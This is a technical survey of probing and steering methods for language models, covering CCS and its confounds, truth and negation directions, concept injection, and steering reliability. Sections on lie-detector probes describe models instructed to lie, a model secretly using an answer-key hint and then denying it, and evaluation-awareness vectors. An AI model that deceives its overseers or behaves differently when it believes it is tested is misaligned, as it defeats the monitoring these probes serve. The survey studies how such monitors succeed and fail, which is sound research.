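They tested CCS on ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They also tried putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly. They note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

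### Contrast pairs or consistency?

Burns and colleagues also tried simpler methods on the same normalised pairs. One of these, taking the first principal component of the differences (PCA), reached 70.1% accuracy, about one percentage point below CCS. Scott Emmons argued in 2023 that most of the performance therefore comes from the contrast pairs and little from the consistency loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues largely agree in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). In their tests, CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would.

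The two methods have more in common than it seems. For any direction, let $u$ and $w$ be the scores of the two normalised members of a pair. PCA looks for the direction that maximises the average of

$$(u - w)^2 = u^2 + w^2 - 2uw.$$

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term is large when the scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA therefore favors directions with both properties, although its formula contains no term for truth or probability.

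In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term of the CCS loss in turn. They used Llama 2 7B and five datasets on which CCS worked well (87–100% accuracy). Training on the confidence term alone still gave 81–100%, but training on the consistency term alone gave only 60–70%.

Their explanation is that a probe can be consistent simply because activations hardly vary along its direction. Every input then gets a probability near 0.5, and the two probabilities add up to about 1 whatever the direction represents. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions along which activations vary a lot. This finds truth only if truth is among the most prominent differences between the members of the pairs.

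### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the CCS loss does not single out truth. A probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. The probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

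They also prove that one can alter any existing probe to give arbitrary answers. Replacing $p$ with $1 - p$ on both versions of a question reverses the probe's answer to it. The loss stays the same if the confidence term treats 0 and 1 alike, as it does in their corrected version.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) argues that adding more rules of logic would not solve the problem. For a statement $x$ and any property $P$, the probabilities of "$x$ is true and has $P$" and "$x$ is false or lacks $P$" add up to 1, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" can be as consistent as a probe for truth.

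These arguments show which solutions the loss permits, but training may not find all of them. For example, a linear probe may be unable to count letters from an activation. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see what training finds, mostly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

The researchers started with film reviews, each followed by the label "positive" in one version and "negative" in the other. The unsupervised methods classified these reviews well. The researchers added "Banana" to both versions of half the reviews and "Shed" to both versions of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and PCA and k-means sorted them by the added word. CCS varied with its random starting point, and many of its 50 probes separated Banana from Shed perfectly.

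Both versions of a review contained the same added word, so subtracting their activations would have cancelled any fixed shift the word caused. The word must instead have changed how the activations encoded the label before it, and subtraction does not remove that interaction.

A more realistic distractor was the opinion of Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert everyone copies. The prompt stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The methods then predicted Alice's stated opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes could give the same answers by only detecting whether the label repeats the word Alice used, so they need not represent anyone's beliefs.

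In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, but it never stated her opinion on the question itself. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer on such texts, although they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly still found the correct topic.

The distractors did not always mislead the unsupervised methods. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" to a topic-classification task, PCA and k-means still identified the topic well. A version of T5 trained further to follow instructions was also less affected, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to produce a similar effect. A classifier trained with labels worked well in all their experiments, so the activations still contained information about the correct answer. The unsupervised methods missed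 it because another feature was more prominent.

The wording of the prompt can change the result even without an artificial distractor. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the unsupervised methods did poorly with the standard prompt and better with a prompt that also included an instruction to read each question literally. Without labels, a researcher would not know which prompt to use.

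One response is to remove more than the last word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalises within each group. If the groups correspond to Banana and Shed, this removes the difference between them. The method improved accuracy in several settings, but the paper acknowledges that once the most prominent difference is gone, the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

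### Statements with "not"

Training on labelled statements does not remove every confound either. Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks, called probes, to classify statements as true or false from the activations of LLaMA 30B, following a method Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published earlier in 2023. The probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts that were not in the training data, but only 37–41% accurate on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Guessing would score about 50%, so the probes had learned something that often gives the wrong answer when a sentence contains "not". Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to only 53–60%.

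They also tried CCS on simple statements paired with their negations. CCS reached a very low loss, but its accuracy was 50–57%. The probes had usually learned to detect negation. At the last layer, they gave an average probability of 0.97 to affirmative statements and 0.04 to negated ones, although about half of each were true. Normalisation should have hidden this difference, but it equalises only the average and spread of the two sets, and the reported probes were small neural networks, which can use other differences.

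*The Geometry of Truth* suggests that the labelled probes may have learned how closely the words in a statement are associated, rather than whether the statement is true. The words in most true affirmative statements are closely associated, as Paris and France are. In "Paris is not in France", the association is just as strong but the statement is false. The same paper found that the probability Llama 2 70B assigns to statements about cities correlates with their truth at 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones.

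### A four-statement example

Suppose an activation consists of three numbers. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is +2 if the city mentioned is in the country mentioned and −2 if it is not. The third is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones.

If we use only the two affirmative statements, subtracting the false one from the true one gives

$$v_A = (1, 2, 1) - (-1, -2, 1) = (2, 4, 0).$$

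This vector contains twice as much association as truth. Truth and association always occur together in affirmative statements, so those statements alone cannot separate them. The same subtraction for the negated statements gives $v_N = (2, -4, 0)$. Adding the two vectors cancels the association and leaves $v_A + v_N = (4, 0, 0)$.

| Statement | True? | Activation | Score on $v_A$ | Score on $v_A + v_N$ |
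|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 2, 1) | 10 | 4 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | (−1, −2, 1) | −10 | −4 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | (1, −2, −1) | −6 | 4 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 2, −1) | 6 | −4 |

With a threshold at zero, the affirmative vector classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. The sum classifies all four correctly.

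In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed a similar account of real models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes their account as placing truth in a two-dimensional subspace. One direction separates true from false whether or not a sentence is negated, like $v_A + v_N$. The other separates them in affirmative sentences and reverses in negated ones, like $v_A - v_N$. Researchers call the second the polarity direction, although it does not simply mark the presence of "not", as the third number in the example does.

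Measurements on Qwen 2.5 1.5B follow the same pattern. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, wrote each fact in all four forms and measured the probability that a true statement scores above a false one. With an axis from affirmative statements, this probability was 0.98 for new affirmative statements but 0.08 for negated ones. With the sum of the affirmative and negated differences, it was 0.95 for negated statements. The cosine similarity between the two differences was −0.415. If the two parts are perpendicular, as in the example, the part that reverses was about 1.6 times as long as the part that does not.

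Vicidomini then mixed affirmative and negated pairs and extracted the main direction of their differences without using the polarity labels. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the direction that reverses and only 0.16 with general truth. In the example, the differences have a squared size of 4 along truth and 16 along association, so a method that selects the direction of largest variation selects association. The same failure occurred with Banana and Shed, but here the distractor comes from ordinary grammar.

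### Truth at different depths

The balance between the two directions changes inside the model. In Llama 2 13B, *The Geometry of Truth* found that the axes for statements about cities and for their negations were opposed in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. The four-statement example can reproduce this sequence. If truth has strength $g$ and association has strength $k$, then

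$$\cos(v_A, v_N) = \frac{g^2 - k^2}{g^2 + k^2}.$$

The cosine is −0.6 when truth has strength 1 and association has strength 2, 0 when their strengths are equal, and 0.6 when truth has strength 2 and association has strength 1. The axes can therefore turn from opposed to aligned only because association weakens and truth strengthens.

Poulis and colleagues measured this in four newer models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, probing every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements was almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onward. Between layers 4 and 10, it ranked nearly all false negated statements above true ones, but in the middle layers it worked on both affirmative and negated statements. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues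 had analysed, each accounted for about 33%. The general direction dominated in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the computation, not a fixed property of how models represent truth.

Vicidomini's affirmative axis still reversed at layer 14 of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, about halfway through, so the middle of a model is not always late enough. *The Geometry of Truth* found a similar reversal in Llama 2 13B, where "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers had opposed truth axes. In the 70B model, the two kinds of statement shared an axis.

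A direction that handles negation can still fail on other statements. At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe trained on simple facts also worked on two facts joined by "and", but it did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on those counting statements scored 0.82 on the same measure, so the activations contained information about their truth. The longer statements may have differed in ways unrelated to counting. In arithmetic, probes worked well on sums with one operation but much worse on those with two or three.

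The direction also changed when Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, the resulting probe was almost perpendicular to the one trained without the question. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations did much better on factual statements with such instructions than without them, scoring 0.96. A truth direction may therefore depend on whether the prompt calls for evaluating the statement.

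One direction may not capture all the information, even when the facts are simple. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, Vicidomini's single axis scored 0.94 and a full linear probe scored 0.99. On a mixture of two harder datasets, the scores were 0.64 and 0.84. Part of the gap probably comes from combining different kinds of facts, because the best direction varied between kinds.

Polarity is a confound in the search for a truth direction, but models also seem to use it to work out what a sentence implies. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) tests this on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, by replacing the part of an activation that represents polarity with the corresponding part from a sentence about a different event. When the replacement came from a sentence with the same polarity, accuracy remained at 87.9–97.5%. When it came from a sentence with the opposite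 polarity, the model's prediction tended to change accordingly.

### Counting the features in a dataset

CCS returns one direction even if a dataset contains several features that differ within its pairs. Schouten and Bloem replaced its training procedure with an eigenvalue problem, which returns a complete list of directions and a number for each. Let $D$ be the matrix whose rows are the differences within pairs, and let $X$ contain all the normalised activations. Their main version solves

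$$(D^T D - X^T X)\,v = \mu v.$$

Most of the terms cancel. For a direction $v$ of length 1 with scores $u_i$ and $w_i$ on the members of pair $i$, what remains is

$$\mu = -2\sum_i u_i w_i.$$

This is the consistency part of the PCA formula without the two terms that reward large scores. The eigenvalue $\mu$ is positive when the members of a pair tend to fall on opposite sides of zero and negative when they tend to fall on the same side. The table compares it with PCA for three invented directions. Along the noise direction, the two members vary independently with a standard deviation of 2.

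| Direction | Scores of the two members | PCA: average of $(u-w)^2$ | $\mu$ per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 and −1, in either order | 4 | 2 |
| Shared topic | both 3 or both −3 | 0 | −18 |
| Noise | unrelated | 8 | 0 |

PCA would find the noise because it varies most, while the new method would find truth. Schouten and Bloem saw a similar result on three datasets when they read activations at the full stop after each answer. PCA scored 51–56% and the new method 93–99%. The new method also has no random starting point, so its result doesn't vary between runs. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, they used the activation at the answer itself. Thirty runs of CCS ranged from 49% to 90%, while the new method scored 82%.

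The eigenvalues show how well a dataset isolates one feature. On Amazon reviews, where CCS was reliable, the first eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, so the pairs differed consistently along one main direction. On SNLI, the eigenvalues declined gradually, so no direction clearly stood out. Across the nine datasets, the eigenvalues were less concentrated where CCS was unreliable.

Schouten and Bloem also applied the method to statements about cities in all four forms. The first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by whether the city and country belonged together, and the third separated affirmative statements from negated ones. These distinctions correspond to the three numbers in the Paris example. The directions were perpendicular, but this is not evidence about the model, because the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be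 chosen to be perpendicular. The method also gives one vector for both detecting and steering a feature, although the best vectors for these two tasks differ when features overlap.

On COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects, two eigenvalues stood out. A typical question describes a man cutting into a queue and asks whether "I confronted him" or "I smiled at him" is the more likely result. CCS averaged 59% on these questions, and the new method's first direction scored 53%. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores and found that this direction separated unpleasant answers from pleasant ones. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best run of CCS. The second principal component from ordinary PCA did about as well, at 71%. Schouten and Bloem could tell from the eigenvalues that the pairs differed in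 two ways, but they needed labels and had to read the examples to learn which difference was truth.

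## How the choice of comparison examples changes the vector

A difference of means describes two sets of examples, so a new comparison set changes the vector even if the examples of the concept stay the same. Suppose set $A$ contains the concept and we can compare it with either set $B$ or set $C$. Writing $\mu$ for a set's average activation, we have

$$\mu_A - \mu_C = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_B - \mu_C).$$

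Switching the comparison examples from $B$ to $C$ adds $\mu_B - \mu_C$, the difference between their mean activations, to the steering vector. This difference does not depend on the target examples $A$. For example, if $A$ contains lies, $B$ contains true answers to the same questions, and $C$ contains true answers to easier questions, the switch adds a direction for difficulty.

### The grader and the grading criterion

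A LessWrong post, *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, used a vector that pointed from a human who judges overall quality to a machine that checks correctness. The two ends differ both in who grades and in what the grader looks for. A commenter separated these differences with 48 tasks, such as naming the capital of Australia, each written with all four combinations of grader and criterion. Let $MC$ be the average activation for a machine checking correctness and $HQ$ the average for a human judging quality, with $MQ$ and $HC$ for the other combinations. The directions for the grader and the criterion are

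$$g = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(MC - HC) + (MQ - HQ)\big], \qquad k = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(MC - MQ) + (HC - HQ)\big],$$

and they add up to $MC - HQ$, the contrast in the post. Comparing $MC$ with $HC$ would have held the criterion fixed. The table shows how closely several directions match the post's vector.

| Direction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| The post's contrast, rebuilt from the new tasks | 0.863 |
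| Correctness instead of overall quality | 0.757 |
| Machine instead of human grader | 0.661 |
| Machine instead of human, with no grading | 0.535 |
| Benchmark instead of real-world use | 0.274 |
| Human observed instead of unobserved | −0.226 |

The "automated grader" vector is therefore slightly closer to the criterion than to the grader. Of these directions, the contrast between benchmarks and real-world use is closest to a model's awareness that it is being evaluated, but it accounts for only about 8% of the vector's squared length. So if steering with this vector makes a model behave worse, we can't conclude that the model behaves worse when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's contrast for Claude Sonnet 4.5 needs the same check, because prompts that announce real and fictional scenarios may also differ in topic or tone.

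### Lie detectors and the prompts behind them

Researchers often collect examples of deception by instructing a model to deceive, which makes the instruction a confound. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, much more than the training data, the layer or the way of combining tokens.

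von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on three models. They wrote about 100 questions for each of 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun circles the Earth. Each model answered every question truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely in the persona. The researchers counted the false answers as lies because they contradict what the model normally says, even though the persona would believe them.

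At first, each answer followed the prompt that produced it. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the persona's prompt, without any information about truth. As a control, the researchers placed both answers after the persona's prompt.

Another test put truth and obedience in conflict. The model had to answer a question such as "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", had the wrong brackets, and the incorrect answer, "[11]", had the right ones.

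The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each figure is the probability that a probe ranks a true answer above a false one, so a figure below 0.5 is worse than guessing.

| Examples used to build the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" asked after honest and deceptive answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
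| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| One pair: "Are you a helpful AI?", yes and no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| One pair: "Are you being deceptive?", yes and no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes, which relied on instructions to deceive, scored below chance when the two answers followed the same prompt. The prompt may not be the only cause, because the false answer in this control is also more likely than the true one and obeys the persona's instructions. The probe built from replies to the same prompt barely changed, which suggests that matching the prompts helps. But when only the wrong answer had the required brackets, this probe nearly always ranked it above the correct answer,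 so matching the prompts did not remove obedience as a confound.

The two probes built from a single pair are plain difference vectors. The one for "Are you being deceptive?" seems to be the only published probe that passes the obedience test, but it ranked most of the personas' lies above true answers. Reversing its sign gives scores of 0.804 on the personas with their own prompts and 0.044 on obedience, similar to the other probes' scores.

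The last row is a probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed to avoid these confounds. In a third of its training examples, the model is told to answer a question wrongly, so the false answer is the obedient one. In the other two thirds, the user asks for a fact, so the true statement is the obedient one. Obedience therefore occurs in two thirds of the true examples and one third of the false ones. By the confound formula, a difference of means would still contain one third of the obedience direction. The researchers instead fitted a classifier, which can remove this remaining component because the examples include all four combinations of truth and obedience.

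The new probe's perfect score on obedience follows partly from this design. Its scores on the personas are better evidence, since its training data contained no personas. They were at least 0.900 on all three models with either arrangement of prompts. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on obedience and on two other tests, one that made false answers more likely and one that gave a character a private false belief. But it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt.

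*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect deception effectively, using a stricter comparison. In one test, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B receives a hint from an answer key and uses it without saying so in its visible answer. Both the honest and deceptive examples contain such a hint, so the hint alone does not distinguish them. The researchers then add a follow-up question to which "Yes" is true in the honest example and a lie in the deceptive one. They score the conversation ending in "Yes" and subtract the score of the same conversation ending in "No". With a linear probe, this cancels whatever the conversation adds equally to both activations, as subtraction within a contrast pair does.

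In the paper's example, the deceptive conversation scored above all 197 honest ones, and the honest conversation scored below all 197 deceptive ones. The deceptive conversation argued for a wrong answer, so the two also differed in correctness. If this difference changes how the model encodes "Yes", subtraction does not remove it, just as subtraction did not remove the effect of "Banana" and "Shed".

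### Concept injection and the list of other words

Experiments on introspection compare one word with a whole list. In 2025 Jack Lindsey added concept vectors to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought and what it was about. To make a vector for a word $w$, he recorded the activation $a(w)$ just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" followed by the word. He then subtracted the average over a list $X$ of 100 other words:

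$$v_X(w) = a(w) - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} a(x).$$

The results may depend on the comparison list $X$. If a model reports a thought about bread when it receives $v_X(\text{bread})$, the list may have contributed to the report. Replacing $X$ with another list $Y$ adds the same vector, the average over $X$ minus the average over $Y$, to every concept's vector.

A natural reply is that large lists should converge. This is correct for random samples from the same population of words. Suppose each word's activation differs from the population average by a vector of length $L$, in unrelated directions. The average over $n$ random words then misses the population average by about $L/\sqrt{n}$, and two vectors for the same concept, made with separate lists, have a cosine similarity of about

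$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/n}.$$

This is 0.50 for lists of one word, 0.91 for lists of ten and 0.99 for lists of 100. The choice of individual words is therefore unimportant in a list of 100.

As a comparison list gets longer, its average approaches the average of the population it was drawn from, and different populations have different averages. If the list contains concrete nouns, the vector for "justice" includes whatever distinguishes abstract words from concrete ones. Most of that component cancels when the list contains abstract nouns instead. Longer lists do not remove the difference between these two vectors, and no population is a neutral comparison for every purpose.

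The list of comparison examples could affect whether a model notices an injected vector. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 500 concepts with Lindsey's method and injected them into Gemma 3 27B. They divided the concepts into 242 that the model detected in at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often, and took the difference between the two groups' average vectors. When they replaced the component of well-detected concepts' vectors along this difference with that of poorly detected ones, the detection rate fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing the rest of each vector instead lowered it to 44.4%. A new list that shifted all the vectors along this direction could therefore raise or lower detection for many concepts at once.

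Another of their results does not depend on the list. Subtracting one concept's vector from another's cancels the list, as long as nobody rescales the vectors first:

$$v_X(A) - v_X(B) = a(A) - a(B).$$

Macar and colleagues injected such differences in both directions for 1,000 pairs of well-detected concepts. In 23.3% of pairs, the model detected both $A - B$ and $B - A$. If detection depended only on how far a vector extends along a single direction, the model could detect at most one difference in each pair, because reversing a vector flips the sign of its component along that direction. The detection mechanism must therefore be more complex, regardless of which list of comparison examples the researchers used.

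A model can also notice an injection without recognising its content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected vectors for 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers but named the right concept in only 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If models detect only that something is unusual, the part of the vector that comes from the list could trigger detection just as the concept could.

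Qwen also gave some false reports under strong steering. At one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. False reports were less common than reports of an injected thought at the same layers, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the whole effect. But a "yes" alone is weak evidence about the concept in the vector's label.

These tests vary the questions but not the comparison words, so they do not settle the objection about lists. Macar and colleagues, for instance, tried seven wordings of the prompt with identical injections. A direct test would build each concept's vector with several lists of comparison words, such as concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs, and check whether the model's reports change. One attempt to test this on Qwen3 4B stopped because that small model did not show the introspective behaviour.

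### Synthetic and natural examples of looping

Researchers can write both sets of examples themselves or take them from the model's own output. A November 2026 experiment in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison of the two. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without training it. Astra found that Qwen often repeated the same lines until it reached the length limit. After Astra edited 0.016% of Qwen's weights, Qwen's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that reached the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%.

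The edit fixed a malfunction and did not add mathematical skill. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) points out that the unedited model already scores 44–52% with its long-form "thinking" mode off. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

*A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activation. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes how Astra found the direction. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It then took the difference of means between the looping and productive texts and rescaled it to length 1 to get a loop direction $u$.

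Astra then changed the output vectors $w_j$ of some neurons in two layers:

$$w_j \;\to\; w_j - \alpha\,(u^{T}w_j)\,u.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the vector's component along $u$. Astra's final edit used $\alpha = 6$, so a vector that used to add 0.5 along the loop direction now subtracts 2.5. In an earlier trial, editing every vector in the two layers with $\alpha = 1$ raised accuracy on training problems from about 9% to 33%. Editing along a random direction instead raised it to only 12.5%, so the choice of direction mattered.

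ZhiW reports that short synthetic texts gave a "substantially more effective" direction than Qwen's real outputs. Barry's results show a smaller advantage. He replaced Astra's trial and error with a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to choose which weights to change and by how much. He ran it once with Astra's direction and once with a difference of means between looping and productive tokens from Qwen's own outputs. The table shows the percentage scores on MATH-500, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and IFEval (following instructions).

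| Edit | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, direction from synthetic texts | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, direction from Qwen's outputs | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 |

The synthetic direction did about 4 points better on both mathematics tests and slightly worse on following instructions. On MATH-500, the gap is about 20 of the 500 problems. Both directions produced most of the improvement.

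The two analyses may differ because they set the strength of the push differently. In Astra's edit, $u$ determines both the direction of the push and how much each $w_j$ changes, so a flaw in $u$ affects both. For each of his two directions, Barry set the strengths separately from the direction itself, using a linear program and tokens from Qwen's own outputs. This could have compensated for some of the flaws in the direction from natural text.

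The synthetic texts probably did better because comparing them isolates looping more effectively. In Qwen's own outputs, looping text comes later than productive text, so the difference between them also reflects position in the text and progress through the problem. It may also reflect difficulty, if the model loops more on hard problems. Each synthetic pair contains the same reasoning with and without the repetition, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the content, and because the texts are short, position can differ less. Averaging out more noise is unlikely to explain the synthetic direction's advantage, since it came from only eight texts.

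Synthetic text also has a disadvantage, because Astra wrote it and Qwen's activations may differ on another model's writing. Astra's style cancels out if it affects looping and productive texts equally, but a vector computed from short, tidy loops might not match the longer loops that Qwen produces. The result for looping may not carry over to concepts such as deception, where a hand-written example can be an obvious caricature of the real behaviour.

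### Finding inputs that match a finished vector

If the original examples might contain a confound, we can also start from the finished vector and look for text that corresponds to it. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* searches for a suffix, a short string added to the prompt, that has the same effect on activations as the vector. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ for prompt $x$, at a few fixed positions just before the reply, and let $h_\ell(x, s)$ be the activations at those positions when the suffix $s$ follows the prompt. In outline, the search minimises

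$$\sum_{\ell} \big\lVert h_\ell(x, s) - \big(h_\ell(x) + \alpha v_\ell\big) \big\rVert^2$$

by repeatedly replacing one token of the suffix with a better one. If the sum reached zero, the prompt with the suffix and the prompt without it would form a contrast pair whose difference was exactly $\alpha v_\ell$.

The thesis tested this on a vector for answering in German, built from German and English versions of the same questions and answers. The suffix reproduced the vector's effect almost perfectly and also worked well on other prompts and models. The search often produces unreadable strings, so in one variant another model rewrites the suffix as fluent text partway through the search. A readable suffix can suggest what a vector does, but other suffixes might match the same activations equally well.

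A newer method generates whole passages. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to take any direction $v$ as input and write text that activates it strongly. The training rewarded each text $x$ by its highest cosine similarity with the direction at any token $t$:

$$s(v, x) = \max_{t}\, \cos\big(v,\, h_t(x)\big),$$

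where $h_t(x)$ is the original model's activation at that token. Anyone can check the output by running the original model on the text, which is not possible with a written description of the direction.

The method was tested on difference-of-means vectors for 334 concepts, with each vector made from 48 positive and 48 negative texts. A judge model read eight texts for each vector and chose the concept from ten descriptions, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

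| Texts shown to the judge | Correct concept |
|---|---|
| Generated to activate the vector | 95.8% |
| Written by the model while steered with the vector | 85.6% |
| Best matches in 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4% |
| New labelled examples of the concept | 99.4% |

The judge chose correctly in 93.7% of cases from just one generated text. Researchers often interpret a direction by looking up the existing passages that activate it most, and the low figure for web text is a reason for caution about this practice.

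The test shows that the vectors contained their concepts, but it does not rule out that they also contained something else. Suppose all the positive examples for cooking were also numbered lists. The generated texts would probably still mention food, and the judge would choose cooking, because none of the ten descriptions mentions lists. To find the confound, someone would have to look through the texts for features that the label does not explain.

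The method may also miss some formatting confounds. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues applied it to sparse autoencoder latents, it failed to activate about 11% of them in eight attempts. Failures were more common for latents related to lists and tables (29%) than for those related to topics (0.1%). The generated texts were also less varied than passages from a corpus, so they could repeatedly show one part of a mixed vector and leave out the rest. Generating texts for $-v$ as well as $v$ would help show what the comparison set contributed.

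## Why a vector that works on average fails on some inputs

A steering vector can make a behaviour more common overall and still make it less likely on many individual inputs. The CAA results for Llama 2 7B Chat don't show whether this happened, because they were averages over 50 questions. Later researchers measured the effect of steering on each question separately.

### Measuring steerability

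The usual tests are multiple-choice questions on which one answer, $y^+$, matches the behaviour and the other, $y^-$, does not. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score called a logit. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how strongly a model favours the matching answer by the gap between the two scores:

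$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-).$$

This gap is the log odds of the matching answer over the other, so a gap of 0 means the two are equally likely. The gap is more useful than the probability when a model already favours an answer, because it can still grow when the probability is 99% and has little room to rise.

Tan and colleagues added each vector with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the resulting gaps. The slope of this line, called the steerability, is how much the gap grows for each additional unit of the vector, either for one question or for the average over a dataset. The table gives an invented example with five questions.

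| Question | Gap at −1 | Gap at 0 | Gap at +1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Average | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1 |

The average gap rises steadily, but the gap falls on two of the five questions. On question 5, adding the vector lowers the probability of the matching answer from 27% to 12%.

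A vector with no consistent effect would move about half of all inputs backward, so 50% is the baseline for judging how often a vector fails. A larger multiplier does not necessarily lower the failure rate. If the changes in the gap follow a normal distribution whose average is 0.44 standard deviations above zero, a third of them are negative. As long as the response is linear, doubling the multiplier doubles both the average and the standard deviation, so the same third of inputs still moves backward.

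### Backward effects and answer letters

Tan and colleagues tested CAA on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Most of the questions came from a collection, written by a language model, about personality, beliefs and attitudes relevant to AI risk. One question is whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved".

The slopes varied widely between datasets and between questions in the same dataset. On one corrigibility dataset, most slopes clustered around a clearly positive value. On the dataset about preferring immediate rewards, they formed two separate clusters. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions. A poor choice of layer does not explain this, because a second search of all the layers for the worst datasets almost always found the same best layer.

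Part of the variation came from the answer format. In some datasets, the vector worked better when the matching answer was labelled A, and in others when it was labelled B. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering towards "Yes" was easier in most datasets. The letter affected how much steering changed the gap, whereas a model's ordinary preference for a letter affects the gap before steering.

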